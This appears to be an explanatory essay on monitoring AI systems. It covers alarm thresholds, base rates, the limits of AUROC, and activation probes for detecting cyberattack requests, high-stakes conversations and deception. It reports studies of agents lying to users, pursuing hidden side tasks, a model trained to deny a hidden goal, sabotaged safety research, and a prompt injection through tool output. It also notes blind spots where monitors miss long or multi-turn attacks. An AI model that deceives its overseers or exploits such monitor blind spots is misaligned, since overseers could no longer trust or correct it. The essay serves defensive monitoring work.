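One can reply that most near ties, such as a language model's choice between two synonyms, don't matter. An overseer who investigated every such disagreement would waste a lot of time.

This is probably true of most near ties, but the exceptions follow a pattern. The choice was a near tie only because the agent's values left out the harm to the colleague. If they had included it, deleting the backup would have been worth 50 and the gap would have been 49.9. An agent with this flaw is likely to face more near ties of the same kind.

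An overseer can test the reply by weighting disagreements with their own costs. For n decisions, the average is

(1/n) Σᵢ |C(sᵢ,aᵢ) − C(sᵢ,âᵢ)|,

where aᵢ is the action the agent took, âᵢ the action the surrogate predicted and C the cost to the overseer. A decision adds nothing if the prediction was right or if the overseer doesn't care which of the two actions the agent takes. VIPER also weights decisions by cost, but it takes the costs from the teacher's values.

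Suppose a surrogate predicts 950 of 1,000 decisions correctly, and the 50 disagreements are all near ties, with a gap of 0.1 in the agent's values. Weighted by those values, the disagreement averages 0.005 per decision. If one of the 50 conceals a harm of 50 and the other 49 make no difference to the overseer, the average weighted by the overseer's values is 0.05, ten times as high. If none conceals a harm, that average is zero, and the reply holds for this sample.

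The overseer only has to judge how harmful the 50 disagreements are, not all 1,000 decisions. But if only one disagreement in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer must still examine about 3,000 disagreements for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful case. It may take less work to list the dangerous actions in advance, such as deleting data or sending money, and check the predictions only where the agent took one of these actions or the surrogate predicted one. Farooq and Iqbal did something similar when they counted disagreements that occurred near another drone.

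The formula treats a missed harm and a false prediction of harm as equally bad. Most overseers would want to weight them differently, and anyone who sets an alarm must do so.

### Base rates and the price of a false alarm

An alarm goes off when a score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If p is the share of all cases that are harmful, t the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

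pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

Suppose 100 cases in a million are harmful, and an alarm has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 95 harmful cases and 9,999 harmless ones, so less than 1 percent of the cases it flags are harmful. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false-positive rate if recall stays at 95 percent.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
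|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The same arithmetic applies to human overseers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that, at one threshold, human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1 percent of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, 1.6 percent of the assignments they flagged would be sabotaged.

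Whether this many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each harmful case caught prevents a loss of 50, so the 95 real alarms in the first row of the table prevent a loss of 4,750. If every alarm leads to a quick review, at a loss of 0.1 each, the reviews lose about 1,000 in total and the alarm is well worth having. If every false alarm instead cuts off an innocent user, at a loss of 1 each, the false alarms lose 9,999 and the overseer would be better off without the alarm.

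If blocking a harmful case prevents a loss of H and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of B, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above B/(B + H). With these numbers, the threshold is about 2 percent.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced this kind of trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

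These weights make a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. But attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the percentage point of false alarms would affect about 10,000 times as many requests, so this weighting would make one missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

### What AUROC leaves out

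Researchers often summarise an alarm's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful cases are, but the share of flags that are correct does. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, gives the example of a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. About 70 percent of its flags are correct when half of all cases are positive, but only about 10 percent are correct when 3 percent of cases are positive.

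AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a "clustered" monitor scores every harmful case above 97 percent of harmless cases but below the remaining 3 percent. A "split" monitor scores 60 percent of harmful cases above every harmless case, and its scores for the other 40 percent have the same distribution as its scores for harmless cases.

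| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 0.97 | 0% | 100% |
| Split | 0.80 | 60% | 62% |

An overseer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1 percent should choose the split monitor, even though its AUROC is much lower. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that recall at a low false-positive rate can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly.

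Real probes show the same kind of gap. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm. The probes take activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B as input. The best design on their development data was an attention probe, which scores each token and learns how much weight to give it.

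McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent their best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes cases. The best language model they prompted or fine-tuned for the same job detected 55 percent but used far more compute.

Half the test cases were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. On such a test set, about 98 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct. If 1 percent of conversations were high-stakes and the error rates stayed the same, about 30 percent of the alarms would be correct.

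*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in a test of deception. The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and a language model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions. The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect false claims.

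The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 21 at 2 percent, and all 37 at 5 percent. These results are close to the clustered monitor's. The probe's figures are imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The false-positive rates are also per turn, while recall is per run, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm may be higher than these rates.

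One method can also have a large advantage over another even when their AUROCs are similar. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the model had stated something it should have known was false. They tested the probes on agents instructed to complete a hidden side task alongside their main task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

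On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions had 0.977. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, with the largest Qwen model as the agent, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3 did. This is strong evidence that the probes separate harmful steps from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would work as well, because the researchers set each threshold using the test episodes.

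### When the inputs change

Kramár and colleagues tested how well their probes worked on inputs unlike the training data. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers trained most of them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

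The results for the cyberattack tests are error rates at the chosen thresholds, not AUROC. The long prompts contained large amounts of computer code, up to about a million tokens. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompts.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
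|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Maximum-score probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

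The attention probe missed about 10 percent of attacks in short prompts but 88 percent in long ones, at the same threshold. On public datasets where the training and test examples were alike, attention probes on a different model had a median AUROC of about 0.98, but that figure does not reflect the failure on long prompts.

Most of the difference comes from how a probe combines its scores for single tokens. Averaging over a long prompt can dilute a strong signal from a short passage. Taking the highest score avoids this, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. The maximum-score probe in the table caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts, so its recall alone would be misleading.

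The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. It did almost as well on long prompts as an attention probe trained on them, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

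Deception probes can also depend heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, their probe detected 94 percent of the denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2 percent when the prompt described the user as being on the free tier.

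This may not be a failure of the probe. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role it may "believe" it has no hidden goal. They count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, so the denial would not be a lie. An overseer who wants to know whether the model has the goal would still get the wrong answer.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and rejects a universal detector. On one dataset, a probe that matched the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374 (worse than guessing) to 0.697. The paper recommends defining specific threats and building a probe for each.

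All these results also depend on the labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If some supposed lies in a test set are honest mistakes, a probe that correctly ignores them will appear to have low recall.

### Setting a threshold in advance

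In practice, an overseer must set the alarm threshold before seeing the cases it will apply to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes under this condition. Its method uses the scores of harmless cases to set a threshold that, with 95 percent confidence, will keep the false-positive rate on similar cases within a chosen limit.

The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If more than 5 percent of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m cases did would be less than 0.95^m, which falls below 5 percent at m = 59. An overseer therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of harmless cases will raise an alarm. With the same confidence, a limit of 1 percent requires 299 cases, and a limit of 0.01 percent, at which about half the alarms in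 the earlier example were real, requires about 30,000.

In one of Gao's tests, which also involved high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate below 5 percent, its recall was 64 percent. The actual false-positive rate was only 0.7 percent, so the monitor missed some cases because the threshold was stricter than the 5 percent limit required.

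In a harder test, an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read a tool's output that contained a malicious instruction, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. With the main monitors, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent produced false alarm rates of 19 to 20 percent. The guarantee on false alarms failed because the test cases differed from the ones Gao had used to set the threshold.

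The number of attempts also matters because false alarms add up. If an alarm has a false-positive rate f each time it checks and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f, the chance of a false alarm on each check, is 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is 40 percent after ten checks and 64 percent after twenty. Even with f at 1 percent, an agent checked at each of 200 steps would set off at least one false alarm in 87 percent of harmless runs. These figures assume that the checks are independent. Checks on the same run rarely are, so the true rate is often lower, but an overseer who reviews whole runs needs the rate per run.

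Gao also found that AUROC can be the wrong training goal. In a test predicting whether a model would refuse a request, a probe trained to do well at false-positive rates below 10 percent had a lower AUROC than the original probe (0.918 versus 0.934). But at the threshold for a 10 percent false-positive limit, it had higher recall (81 percent versus 78 percent) and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a version for a 5 percent limit did worse than the original.

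### Probes as a first filter

A probe that takes little compute can still be useful if an alarm leads only to a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 20 to 40 percent could be reasonable for a first filter, since their probes' recall was much higher there. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's output for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it used the language model for less than 10 percent of prompts.

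A second check helps with rare harms because the first has already removed most of the harmless cases. In the example with a million cases, the first alarm flags 95 harmful cases and 9,999 harmless ones. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 90 of those harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from less than 1 percent to 47 percent, while recall falls from 95 to 90 percent.

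That calculation is optimistic if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes, since adding a language model improved the results even when it was less accurate than the probe.
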